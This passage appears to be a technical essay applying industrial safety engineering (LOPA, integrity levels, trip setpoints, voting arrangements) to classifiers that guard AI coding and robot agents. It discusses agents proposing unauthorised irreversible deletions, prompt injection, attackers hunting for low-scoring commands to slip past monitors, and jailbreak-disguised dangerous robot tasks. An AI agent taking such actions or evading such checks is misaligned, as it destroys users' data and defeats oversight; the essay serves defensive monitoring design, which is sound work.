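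The stress test shows the same problem in real data. Of the 253 actions, 160 reached the classifier, and fixed rules allowed the rest. Counting only those 160, BestHub gives a spurious-block rate of 31.9% and a miss rate of 70.3%. The first rate is higher and the second lower than they would be across all 253 actions, although the classifier's decisions are the same. The figures also imply that about 51 hazardous actions never reached the classifier. Counting only the 160 is useful for improving the classifier, but estimating how many harmful actions will run requires counting all 253.

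Users notice how many blocks they get in a session or a day. If errors are independent and each checked action has a probability *f* of being spuriously blocked, the chance of at least one spurious block in *n* checked actions is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. For a session of 500 checked actions at *f* = 0.4%, that is about 86%, with an average of two spurious blocks per session.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. An agent that keeps trying to push to a repository the classifier does not trust may be blocked several times in one session and not at all in the next ten. If errors cluster this way, more sessions will have none, even if the average is still two. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May 2026 had included a denial. With independent errors at 0.4%, that would imply only about 26 checked actions per session. Sessions could be longer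 if blocks cluster or if *f* is lower at Gusto. Anthropic presents the 10% as evidence that auto mode does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure combines correct and spurious denials, so it can't establish either claim.

The closest equivalent of a plant's spurious trip rate is the number of spurious blocks per hour. An agent that makes 100 checked actions an hour at *f* = 0.4% gets a spurious block about every two and a half hours. A developer who runs ten such agents at once gets four an hour at the same error rate.

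It also matters whether the team counts blocks or interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. This figure includes only the three of the seven denials that reached the user.

### How plants set the safety target

Process engineers decide how much harm they will tolerate, then work backwards to the reliability they need. They usually use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which the chemical industry developed in the 1990s. The analyst estimates how often something starts a dangerous sequence, multiplies that frequency by each protection layer's probability of failure, and compares the result with a target. If the result is too high, the analyst uses the gap to calculate the probability of failure on demand (PFD) that a further layer must achieve.

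*Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020), from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, analyses the overfilling of a petrol tank. Chambers modelled the example on the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. The site fills tanks 50 times a year, and operators open the valves to the wrong tank about once in 200 attempts, so this mistake happens about 0.25 times a year. An explosion also requires ignition (probability 0.8) and calm weather (0.03). Three layers of protection can prevent it: an alarm with an operator's response, a second operator's check of the level, and an automatic trip. Chambers assigns each a failure probability of 0.1.

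0.25 × 0.8 × 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000006 explosions a year

The target is 0.0000001 explosions a year, so a new layer would need a PFD of about 0.017. But four other events could overfill the tank, such as a faulty level gauge or a ship that delivers too much fuel. Together, the five events would cause about 0.000022 explosions a year, which lowers the required PFD to 0.0046. Chambers has reviewed many studies that covered only one cause and so specified too little protection.

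The faulty gauge also shows why layers have to be independent. The high-level alarm reads from that gauge, so if the gauge sticks, the alarm fails too. Chambers therefore gives the alarm no credit in that row of the calculation.

In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) treat the independence of layers as the method's most important rule. Bridges and Dowell were principal authors of the first LOPA textbook. According to the paper, if the layers are not independent, analysts cannot use LOPA and need a more detailed method, such as a fault tree. Even with independent layers, the result is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

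They also insist that a layer's failure probability include everything that could disable it. Several companies found that their pressure relief valves failed on 0.1% to 2% of demands. However, the separate valves that isolate them for maintenance had been left closed by mistake about 1% to 4% of the time, despite tags certifying that they were open. An industry committee therefore set the failure probability of the whole arrangement at 0.1 until a site could prove a lower one. Likewise, the miss probability of an action guardrail has to include the hazardous actions that bypass it.

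### Integrity levels and demand modes

Engineers sort required reliability into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016), a paper on protecting particle accelerators, lists the IEC 61508 bands for these levels.

| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
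|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Considering only the wrong tank, Chambers's site would need a SIL 1 function. With all five causes, it needs SIL 2.

The middle column applies to functions that have to act no more than once a year, according to HSE guidance on control systems. Functions that have to act more often count as high demand, and engineers rate them by their failures per hour. Vatn explains that if a high-demand function breaks, it will probably be needed before anyone can make the plant safe. Accidents then happen about as often as breakdowns, however many demands there are.

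Guardrails for busy agents count as high-demand under this definition. A team whose agents propose 10,000 actions a day would face about ten hazards a day at *h* = 0.1%. But the reason for switching to failures per hour does not apply to a classifier, because a classifier does not stay broken after a failure as a valve does. The expected number of misses is the number of hazardous actions multiplied by *m*, however often those actions occur.

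### A worked target for irreversible deletions

Suppose a company's agents attempt ten unauthorised, irreversible deletions a year, and the company will tolerate one actual loss every 20 years, or 0.05 a year. The ten attempts correspond to Chambers's 0.25 wrong tanks. The company could estimate its number the same way, by multiplying the number of deletions its agents propose by the share that nobody authorised.

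Required combined miss probability = 0.05 / 10 = 0.005

With *m* = 0.17, the guardrail alone would let through 1.7 deletions a year, 34 times the acceptable number. The company's other layers must have a combined failure probability of at most 0.005 / 0.17, or about 0.03. One further layer that fails one time in ten would still leave too many losses, at 0.17 a year. Two such layers would reduce that to 0.017.

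The first could be restricted credentials, which make most deletions impossible regardless of the classifier's output. The second could be backups, which keep a deletion from becoming a permanent loss but do not stop the deletion itself. Chambers notes that LOPA treats the two kinds of layer the same way in its arithmetic.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the agent's credentials also allow it to delete the backups, one mistake in setting permissions removes both layers, just as the stuck gauge disables the alarm. The calculation should then give the backups no credit for attempts that use those credentials. A company could restore independence by keeping the backups under a separate account that no agent can use.

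Different causes also need separate rows. The 17% miss rate is for overeager actions, and deletions caused by prompt injection would have their own frequency and miss probability. If the miss rate for overeager actions were about 30%, the upper end of its confidence interval, the other layers would need a combined failure probability of at most 0.017, which two layers at 0.1 each would still meet.

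Bridges and colleagues call it a major problem that analysts borrow failure probabilities from a list without checking that the equipment on site achieves them. The same valve can be far less reliable with acid than with clean gas. A company that uses Anthropic's 17% for its own deletions does much the same, so it should treat the result as provisional until it has tested the guardrail on its own hazardous actions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) also takes its values from published results for comparable components. For a caregiving robot, it assigns a 95% probability of success to one layer of protection and 90% to another. It calls the figures illustrative and says their purpose is "not to certify a real deployment".

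### Why this is not a certified integrity level

With ten attempts a year, the arrangement counts as high demand, so its SIL depends on the hourly rate of losses. The expected 0.05 losses a year, divided by 8,760 hours, come to about 0.000006 an hour, which falls in the band for SIL 1. A company might still be tempted to advertise the arrangement as "SIL 2", because its combined miss probability of 0.005 falls in the SIL 2 band for low demand. The guardrail on its own, with a miss probability of 0.17, does not reach even the lowest low-demand band.

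Even a matching number would not be enough. HSE explains that IEC 61508 also sets requirements at each level for fault tolerance, fault detection, and the methods the system's makers use from the first specification through to maintenance. The operator must also show that the system achieves the required integrity in practice.

According to Carrone, the level mainly guides how rigorously software must be developed. Because software faults are systematic, he considers it infeasible to measure their probability directly. Even following every development rule does not prove that the software meets the failure rate.

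Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, are more willing to quantify AI errors. Braband works for the rail company Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the certification company TÜV Rheinland. They argue that a machine-learning system is a statistical model with a probability of error, and that engineers should count this probability toward the budget for dangerous random failures. IEC 61508 lists AI as "not recommended" for SIL 2 to SIL 4, but they read that entry as applying to AI that corrects faults in a control system, not AI that performs the control function.

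Their approach supports using *m* in a calculation like the one for deletions. But it requires a model that assessors can examine and training data that represent the conditions of use, and attackers can change those conditions.

A company also could not easily rely on a good service record. The scheme that Braband and Schäbe cite requires three million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. A thousand agents running continuously would accumulate three million hours in about four months. But a guardrail that misses 17% of hazardous actions will not stay failure-free for long, and changing the model behind the classifier would create a different system with no service record.

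The company can still use the calculation to find out how much protection it lacks. Others can check and correct a statement such as "We estimate 0.02 losses a year, assuming independent layers", but claiming a SIL would imply a formal assessment that nobody has carried out.

### The target for spurious blocks

The limit on spurious blocks starts from the number that people will tolerate. If that number is *S* over a period with *N* checked actions, the formula for spurious blocks gives:

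f ≤ S / [N(1 − h)]

If a developer's agents make 500 checked actions a day and the developer will accept one spurious block a day, *f* needs to be about 0.2% or less. Auto mode, at 0.4%, would produce two spurious blocks a day.

The developer may mind only the spurious blocks that interrupt them. According to Anthropic, the agent usually retries once after a spurious block and finds another way. If only a share *r* of spurious blocks reaches a person, the number of interruptions is *N*(1 − *h*)*fr*. In OpenAI's snapshot, three of the seven denials reached the user. With *r* = 3/7, a limit of one interruption a day allows an *f* of up to 0.47%, so 0.4% would meet it. Seven denials are too few to determine *r*, and some of them may have been correct, so a team would need to measure its own value.

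Some process engineers doubt that such calculations are worthwhile. The engineering consultancy Kenexis prefers a simple rule based on cost. If a spurious trip would shut down the plant and cost more than, say, $500,000, the designers add enough redundancy that one faulty device cannot cause a trip. Otherwise they add none. Kenexis argues that this gives better designs than calculating trip rates and is easier to justify to the people paying for the equipment.

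The objection is weaker for guardrails. A spurious trip in a plant may happen once in several years, so engineers have to predict the rate from component data. A guardrail may produce spurious blocks every day, so a team can count them within weeks and compare the count with its limit. Kenexis's question about cost still helps in choosing the limit, because a block that stalls an overnight job until morning costs far more than one that leads to an immediate retry.

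A team could instead require that a certain share of blocks be correct, since users may stop trusting a guardrail whose blocks are usually wrong. But this share depends on *h*. If the agents improve and propose half as many hazardous actions, the share falls even though users are interrupted no more often, so the guardrail could miss its target because the agents became safer. A limit on the number of spurious blocks avoids this problem.

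With both targets set, the team can see what a stricter guardrail would achieve. Suppose the company in the deletion example used auto mode's fast filter alone. The requirement on its other layers could be relaxed only modestly, from a combined failure probability of about 0.03 to about 0.08, while its developers would face 21 times as many spurious blocks. Recoverable backups reduce the losses without blocking anything. Bridges and colleagues have seen plants make the equivalent mistake of asking how reliable a new trip function must be before asking whether the risk is already tolerable or whether something else would reduce it better. These plants end up with too many trip functions and many spurious shutdowns.

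### Different targets for different actions

A single pair of targets for all actions would be too strict for some and too lax for others. Overwriting a scratch file and deleting a customer database are both missed hazards if nobody authorised them, but only the deletion matters much. Anthropic has used a scale from 0 to 10, reflecting both severity and reversibility, to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A fully reversible action confined to the local workspace scores 0. Deleting rows from a live production database that customers depend on scores 7, and an irreversible, company-wide harm such as leaking all the source code scores 10.

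The figures below are invented, but they show how a team could set targets for three classes of action over a year.

| | Local and reversible | Shared but recoverable | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked actions | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Hazardous attempts | 200 | 50 | 10 |
| Tolerable losses | 50 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Required combined *m* | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Tolerable spurious blocks | 100 | 50 | 50 |
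| Required *f* | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |

The team accepts 200 spurious blocks a year in total, about four a week. Because irreversible actions are rare, it can allow an *f* 50 times as high for them as for local ones. A filter as strict as auto mode's first stage, with an *f* of 8.5%, would cause about 84 spurious blocks a year if the team applied it only to irreversible actions, compared with about 9,400 if it covered all actions.

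Both companies already treat classes of action differently, although neither has published numerical targets for them. In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI says it wants developers to move quickly on low-risk actions and higher-risk actions to be explicit. Anthropic's classifier skips ordinary edits inside the project and never approves exfiltration, so Anthropic in effect accepts any number of spurious blocks in the exfiltration class.

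For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. In LOPA terms, this adds a human layer. In its guidance, HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to act correctly on one demand in ten. It allows one in a hundred at best, and only where a site has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps checking that they work.

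Someone also has to put each action in the right class, and analysts at industrial plants have both underestimated and overestimated hazards. Bridges and colleagues write that before the Buncefield explosion, most analysts would have expected an overfilled petrol tank to cause a pool of burning fuel, not a massive explosion, and would have dismissed the layers of protection now considered necessary as excessive. Some teams, by contrast, assume that a vessel will burst as soon as the pressure passes the relief valve's setting, when a rupture would be expected only at three or four times the vessel's rated pressure.

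An agent's command can be just as misleading. For instance, `make clean` looks local and reversible but may not be. If it isn't and the guardrail puts it in the first class, the guardrail tolerates a miss probability of 0.25 for an action whose limit should be 0.005. The team has to count such misclassified actions in the irreversible class when it measures *m*, or it will underestimate *m* for that class.

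## Setting the threshold for a block

Many detectors give each action a risk score, and the guardrail blocks any action that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed hazards (*m*) but increases spurious blocks (*f*). Some classifiers output only yes or no, but instructing one to block in uncertain cases has much the same effect as lowering a threshold. A team with targets for both errors needs a threshold that meets both, which may not exist.

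### Where a plant puts its trip setpoint

In an industrial plant, the threshold is the trip setpoint, the measured value at which the safety function acts. It has to lie beyond anything normal operation produces but short of the value at which damage begins. For nuclear plants, US regulations require a setpoint at which automatic action corrects the problem before the plant exceeds a safety limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) describes an acceptable method for choosing it.

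Engineers start from the analytical limit, the value by which the safety analysis assumes protection has begun. ISA (2000) points out that this limit does not normally account for the accuracy of the installed instruments. If a pressure sensor reads 2 bar too low, a trip set at the limit acts only when the true pressure is 2 bar above it. Engineers therefore set the trip short of the limit, with a margin for sensor error, drift between calibrations and changes in the surroundings.

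The margin has to cover each random source of error with 95% probability at 95% confidence. NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), an earlier draft that was never an official position, explains this "95/95" criterion. Engineers have only a sample of measurements, so they widen their estimate until there is at least a 95% probability that it covers at least 95% of all errors. If they have too few measurements for that, NRC expects them to use a worst-case bound and document why.

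A wider margin protects the limit better but moves the setpoint closer to normal operation, where ordinary fluctuations can cause spurious trips. More accurate instruments require less margin, which makes it easier to avoid both spurious trips and breaches of the limit.

*Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations* (Gould, PTQ *Revamps 2025 Issue*, 2025) describes a refinery steam system in which a spray of water keeps the steam from overheating the pipes. In a simulation of one spray failure, the steam levelled off at 393°C, so Gould proposed a trip at 400°C, subject to a simulation of a total loss of spray water. The article also describes a trip at a lower setpoint with a five-minute delay, which gives the ordinary control system a chance to recover from a mild failure before the safety function shuts down the steam plant.

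The delay has to leave enough time to act. InstMC, Britain's Institute of Measurement and Control, cites a rule of thumb that a safety function should respond in less than half the time between the trip point and the accident. Gould's function needs 15 to 60 seconds to sense the temperature and close the valve. If the five-minute delay counts as part of the response, the total is up to six minutes, so the rule requires more than 12 minutes between the trip point and the damage.

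Much shorter delays remove electrical noise. The function can ignore a spike that lasts a fraction of a second, or compare the average of several readings with the setpoint. An action guardrail has no such series of readings, because the agent proposes an action once and waiting does not make the action any clearer.

A classifier's verdicts can still be unstable. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports how often four guard models' verdicts flipped. ShieldAgent, which blocks too much, flipped on 8.7% of safe examples and 2.2% of unsafe ones. TS-Guard, which misses more than it wrongly blocks, flipped on 0.7% of safe examples and 8.6% of unsafe ones. Averaging several scores for an action would remove some of this variation, but it would not help with an action that the model misjudges every time.

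### The operating curve

Gould could put a setpoint between the expected 393°C and the pipes' design temperature. A classifier's scores rarely leave such a gap between harmless and hazardous actions. Some harmless actions look dangerous and some hazardous ones look routine, so the scores overlap and any threshold misclassifies some actions. The pairs of *f* and *m* at all possible thresholds form the detector's operating curve. Statisticians usually plot 1 − *m* against *f* and call the result a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

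Anthropic published one point for auto mode's fast filter, with *f* at 8.5% and *m* at 6.6% on real overeager actions. Suppose that the filter produced scores, and that the scores of harmless and hazardous actions followed two bell curves of equal width. For a threshold *t*, the errors would be:

f = 1 − Φ(t)

m = Φ(t − d)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, and *d* is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The published point gives *d* ≈ 2.88, which determines the rest of the curve.

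| Threshold | *f* | *m* |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 20% | 2% |
| Published point | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Higher | 2% | 20% |
| High | 0.4% | 41% |
| Very high | 0.1% | 58% |

If Anthropic had reduced *f* to 0.4% by raising the filter's threshold, about 41% of hazardous actions would have got through. With the reasoning stage added, auto mode has the same *f* but an *m* of 17%. The second stage therefore improved the trade-off between spurious blocks and missed hazards, which raising the threshold alone would not have done. The 41% is a rough estimate because it depends on the assumed bell curves and on only 52 hazardous actions.

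### Weighing the costs of the two errors

One way to choose a point on the curve is to put a price on each error. Let *C_b* be the cost of a spurious block, *C_h* the cost of a missed hazard, and *p* the probability that a particular action is hazardous, given everything the guardrail knows about it. Blocking the action has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C_b*, because the block is a mistake only if the action is harmless. Allowing it has an expected cost of *pC_h*. Blocking is cheaper when *pC_h* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C_b*, which gives:

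Block if p > C_b / (C_b + C_h)

If a spurious block wastes $3 of a developer's time and a missed hazard costs $30,000, the guardrail should block any action whose probability of being hazardous is above 3 / 30,003, or about 0.01%.

This rule is very strict. If one action in a thousand is hazardous, then with no evidence about a particular action, its probability of being hazardous is already ten times the threshold. The guardrail should therefore block every action unless there is good evidence that it is safe. On the bell-curve model above, it would block 26% of harmless actions to reduce the share of hazardous actions it misses to 1.3%.

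Under this rule, auto mode's fast filter is also better alone than with the reasoning stage. For 10,000 actions with ten hazards, errors cost about $22,000 with the filter alone and about $51,000 with both stages. The filter alone makes about 800 more spurious blocks, but it misses one fewer hazard, which saves more than those blocks cost. The two arrangements cost the same when a missed hazard is about 780 times as expensive as a spurious block, so at $3 a block, the reasoning stage is worth adding only if the average missed hazard costs less than about $2,300.

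Few developers would accept that exchange, for reasons the rule leaves out. The rule assumes that the 800th block is no worse than the first, but people who face too many blocks may switch the guardrail off, which makes a higher threshold better. It also assumes that every miss causes harm, although other safeguards may prevent it. If backups and restricted credentials fail 3% of the time, the expected loss from a miss falls from $30,000 to $900 and the threshold rises to 0.33%. A single value of *C_h* also cannot fit every class of action, so a team would need several thresholds.

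Finally, a probability as small as 0.01% is hard to check. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 allowed actions are hazardous, a team would have to review about 30,000 of them and find no hazards.

### Putting a ceiling on one error

A team that cannot agree on prices can set a ceiling on one error and make the other as small as possible. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. They proved that the best rule compares how likely the evidence would be in each case:

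L = probability of this score if hazardous / probability of this score if harmless

The guardrail blocks when *L* exceeds a cut-off, and the team lowers the cut-off until *f* reaches its ceiling. No other rule that uses the same score and respects the ceiling has a lower *m*. The expected-cost rule differs only in setting the cut-off at *C_b*(1 − *h*) / (*C_h* *h*), or about 0.1 in the example. The ceiling method requires neither prices nor the hazard share, so its cut-off does not change if the agents start to propose fewer hazardous actions.

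On the fast filter's estimated curve, a ceiling of 0.2% on *f* would let half of the hazardous actions through, while a ceiling of 1% on *m* would require blocking 29% of harmless actions. No threshold meets both ceilings, so a team that wants both needs a better detector or more layers of protection. Setting two ceilings makes this conflict obvious, whereas the expected-cost rule always produces a threshold, even for a poor detector.

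The NRC's 2014 draft limits false alarms when technicians check whether a setpoint has drifted. A narrow tolerance finds more faulty instruments but also flags more healthy ones. NRC staff considered it an appropriate balance to use a tolerance that covers 95% of normal changes, so 5% of checks on healthy instruments raise a false alarm. That may be tolerable for an occasional calibration, but at that rate an agent with 500 checked actions a day would get 25 spurious blocks.

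### A middle band for closer review

A guardrail with two thresholds can allow actions that score below the lower one, block those above the upper one and send the rest for closer review. Suppose a review costs *C_r* and always gives the right answer. Reviewing is cheaper than allowing when *p* is above *C_r* / *C_h*, and cheaper than blocking when *p* is below 1 − *C_r* / *C_b*. If a review costs $1 and the other costs are unchanged, review is the cheapest option when *p* is between 0.003% and 67%. If a review costs $3 or more, it is never the cheapest option, because blocking costs no more than reviewing.

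Real reviewers make mistakes, which makes reviewing less attractive. Auto mode has no upper threshold, because its fast filter never blocks an action outright.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tests an open-source guardrail of the same name, with 170 rules that match patterns in commands and give one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. Yang wrote and labelled 300 scenarios, of which the guardrail should allow 133, warn about 38 and block 129. In the results, *f* includes warnings on harmless actions, although an action still runs after a warning. The last column applies the $3 and $30,000 prices to 10,000 actions with ten hazards.

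| Guardrail | *f* | *m* | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 0% | 88.4% | $265,000 |
| NeMo Guardrails with DeepSeek-V3 | 96.2% | 0% | $29,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge | 7.5% | 2.3% | $9,000 |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 2.3% | 5.4% | $17,000 |
| AgentTrust, rules and judge | 9.0% | 0.8% | $5,000 |

The blocklist looked for well-known dangerous commands such as `rm -rf /` and missed 114 of the 129 hazardous actions. NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's toolkit for controlling chatbots. Yang adapted it to ask the language model DeepSeek-V3 whether each action was safe. This version flagged almost every action and performed about the same as blocking them all. Yang blames the toolkit's chatbot design. DeepSeek-V3 made far fewer spurious blocks when it judged actions directly, so the problem was probably in the toolkit or the prompt.

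The rules missed seven hazardous actions and the DeepSeek judge missed three, although Yang describes the rules as better than the judge in every respect. The rules took about 2 milliseconds against the judge's 1.3 seconds, and gave the correct verdict in 95.0% of scenarios against 82.3%. Both percentages depend on the test's unusually high share of hazardous actions. At the assumed prices, the judge costs about half as much as the rules.

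In the combined version, a block by the rules is final. Every other action goes to the judge, and the stricter of the two verdicts applies. This reduced misses but roughly quadrupled *f*, partly because the judge flagged routine work such as copying files to a staging server (a test copy of a live system). Yang recommends the combination for high-stakes environments and the rules alone for interactive coding.

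A pilot narrowed the band by consulting the judge only when the rules returned "warn" or "review". Yang reports that this kept about 80% of the reduction in misses for about 30% of the increase in spurious blocks. That implies an *f* of about 4.3%, an *m* of about 1.7% and an expected cost of about $6,500. The narrower band would cost slightly more than the full combination but halve the spurious blocks.

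The differences between the better guardrails come from a handful of scenarios. On a second set of 630 scenarios, the combination again lowered *m*, from 6.4% to 0.3%, and raised *f*, from 2.1% to 4.8%. But Yang had added rules after seeing which of those scenarios the guardrail missed, so these results don't show how well the rules work on unfamiliar actions.

### Calibrated scores

The expected-cost rule works only if the guardrail's scores are real probabilities. A score is *calibrated* if, for example, 20% of the actions that score 20% turn out to be hazardous. A detector can rank actions well without being calibrated. AgentTrust gives a verdict a confidence of 0.97 if the session matches a known sequence of attack steps, 0.95 if both of its checks on a single action find something, 0.80 if one does and 0.60 if neither does. Yang chose these numbers so that stronger evidence gets a higher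 value. They do not measure how often the verdict is right, so a team could not compare them with a 0.01% threshold.

To calibrate a detector, a team scores labelled actions that it did not use for training and fits a curve from each score to the share of those actions that were hazardous. The result is correct only for the hazard share in that set, *h_test*. To use it elsewhere, the team converts each probability to odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), and adjusts them:

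Odds in use = odds in test × [h / (1 − h)] / [h_test / (1 − h_test)]

If half of the test actions were hazardous but only one in a thousand is hazardous in real use, a score of 50% on the test corresponds to a 0.1% probability of hazard in real use. The 0.01% threshold corresponds to a test score of about 9%. This conversion assumes that both the harmless and the hazardous actions in the test resemble those in real use, which is not true if the test contains unusually difficult cases.

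### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control avoids the need for calibrated scores. It uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that limits the average error on future actions. To keep *m* at or below a limit α, a team collects *n* hazardous actions, scores them, and picks the highest threshold at which the number missed, *k*, satisfies:

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next, unseen action as though the guardrail had missed it. With 52 hazardous actions, as in Anthropic's test, and a limit of 5%, the guardrail may miss at most one. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 examples, and with exactly 99 the guardrail may miss none. The same method can limit *f*, and examples for it are easier to find. With 10,000 harmless calls and a limit of 0.2%, the guardrail may block at most 19.

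The guarantee holds for any detector, but only if the examples and the next action are *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. An attacker who searches for low-scoring commands breaks this condition. A new version of the agent may also break it, and so can the way a team collects examples. Anthropic's 52 actions, for instance, leave out any harm that nobody noticed.

Even when the condition holds, the limit holds only on average across the sets of examples the team might have drawn, so the true *m* could be higher with an unlucky set. The nuclear 95/95 criterion addresses that risk. If a team sets its threshold just below the lowest score among *n* hazardous examples, the probability that the true *m* is above 5% is at most 0.95^*n*. The team needs 59 examples to bring this below 5%. Anthropic's 52 would give only 93% confidence.

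Neither method prevents a high *f*. If one of the 59 hazardous actions looks entirely routine, a threshold low enough to catch it may also block most of the agent's harmless work.

### Training that moves along the curve

Developers can also change the balance between the two errors during training. Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard, a small language model that checks each tool call before it runs, on pairs of simulated tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same history up to a risky step, and then the agent acts safely in one and unsafely in the other. The first round of training left StepGuard too strict. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and learns from their scores, and gave more weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, the model was judging less accurately.

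| Training | *f* | *m* |
|---|---|---|
| First round only | 30.7% | 8.9% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Adjustable weights (StepGuard) | 21.6% | 13.6% |
| More safe examples | 15.5% | 23.8% |
| Fixed extra weight on safe actions | 14.6% | 22.5% |

Most of these changes reduced one error and increased the other, much as changing the threshold would. Zheng and colleagues prefer the adjustable weights because they bring the two error rates closer together while keeping *m* fairly low. But equal rates are not necessarily a good target. If nearly all actions are harmless, an *f* of 21.6% means more than 2,000 spurious blocks in 10,000 actions.

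The adjustable weights did better when StepGuard guarded a working agent. The agent completed 90.7% of ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, compared with 85.3% with standard reinforcement learning. On the harder AgentDyn, it completed 66.7%, compared with 60.0%. The share of attacks that succeeded was only 0.3 percentage points higher on each.

The team also examined all 575 of StepGuard's errors on five benchmarks, three of which test verdicts on completed tasks instead of single actions. Of the 307 spurious verdicts, 134 (43.6%) concerned harmless use of sensitive tools. Another 79 involved suspicious material that the agent had handled safely, for example by ignoring a planted instruction, and 64 more flagged inefficient or untidy work as a safety problem. The 268 misses were more varied, and the largest group, 53, involved malicious intent.

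Raising the threshold would let through harmful uses of sensitive tools along with harmless ones, so separating the two requires more evidence about each action.

### What spurious blocks do to finished work

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much work an agent still finishes under guardrails of different strictness. The researchers gave an agent controlling a simulated household robot 300 safe tasks and 300 dangerous ones, such as starting a fire. They disguised the dangerous requests with five kinds of jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's safety training). Six guardrails, some in several versions, checked the instruction, the plan or each movement.

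The results below are for an agent that plans with GPT-4o. Error rates are per task, and *m* is the share of dangerous tasks in which the guardrail never intervened.

| Guardrail | *f* | *m* | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.7% | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec | 3.4% | 80.5% | 35.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard on the plan, with image | 11.7% | 66.1% | 34.1% | 57.9% |
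| EMBGuard on the plan, with image | 19.4% | 66.2% | 31.2% | 50.5% |
| Llama Guard on the plan, text only | 21.7% | 44.4% | 21.2% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard on the plan, text only | 31.1% | 38.0% | 19.6% | 45.8% |
| RoboSafe | 91.0% | 7.2% | 5.8% | 11.3% |

In most rows, the completion rate is close to 64.8% × (1 − *f*), as expected if the guardrail stopped tasks at random and every stopped task failed. RoboSafe does somewhat better than this formula predicts, probably because it can suggest a corrected action instead of ending the task. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, RoboSafe blocked fewer safe tasks (74.9%) and the agent completed more of them (20.7%).

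Adding a camera image to the input of Llama Guard or EMBGuard reduced spurious blocks but increased misses, much as raising a threshold would. Wang and colleagues suggest that an image full of ordinary household objects makes a dangerous request look less alarming.

Llama Guard did better on both measures when it read only the text of the instruction than when it read the text of the plan. With the instruction alone, its rate of spurious blocks (*f*) was 2.7% and its rate of missed hazards (*m*) was 40.0%. The team thinks it blocked more safe tasks when reading plans because a detailed plan contains verbs that look riskier out of context.

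A guardrail that judges single actions fairly well may still prevent little harm. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested guardrails for agents that operate a desktop computer. The best one correctly classified 79.9% of 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The researchers then used it to guard an agent on 45 ordinary tasks in which they had made an unsafe shortcut available. With the guardrail, the number of tasks the agent completed safely stayed at 28, and the number it completed unsafely fell only from 17 to 15.

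## Combining several detectors by voting

If no threshold on a single detector meets both targets, a team can add detectors and combine their outputs by voting. Letting any one detector block an action reduces missed hazards, but each detector adds its own spurious blocks. Requiring all of them to flag an action before it is blocked reduces spurious blocks but increases misses. Process engineers face the same choice when they install several sensors or valves, and they have formulas for both effects.

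### Voting in a plant

Engineers write a voting arrangement as MooN, meaning the function acts when at least M of its N devices vote to trip. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* explains the four most common arrangements using switches in a circuit whose loss of power shuts down the plant.

A 1oo1 arrangement is a single switch. In 1oo2, two switches sit in series, so either can cut the power. If one welds shut, the other can still trip the plant, but if either breaks, it causes a spurious trip. In 2oo2, the switches sit in parallel and both must open to trip the plant. One broken switch no longer stops the plant, but one welded switch prevents a trip. In 2oo3, any two of three switches can cause a trip, so it tolerates one fault of either kind.

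The table combines Ye's formulas with Kenexis's example figures. As before, λ is one device's rate of hidden faults and τ is the time between tests. The new symbols are *s*, the rate of faults that make one device vote to trip when there is no hazard, and *r*, the time it takes to repair that device.

| Arrangement | PFD formula | STR formula | PFD | STR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λτ / 2 | s | 0.033 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
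| 1oo2 | (λτ)² / 3 | 2s | 0.0014 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2oo2 | λτ | 2s²r | 0.066 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2oo3 | (λτ)² | 6s²r | 0.0043 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

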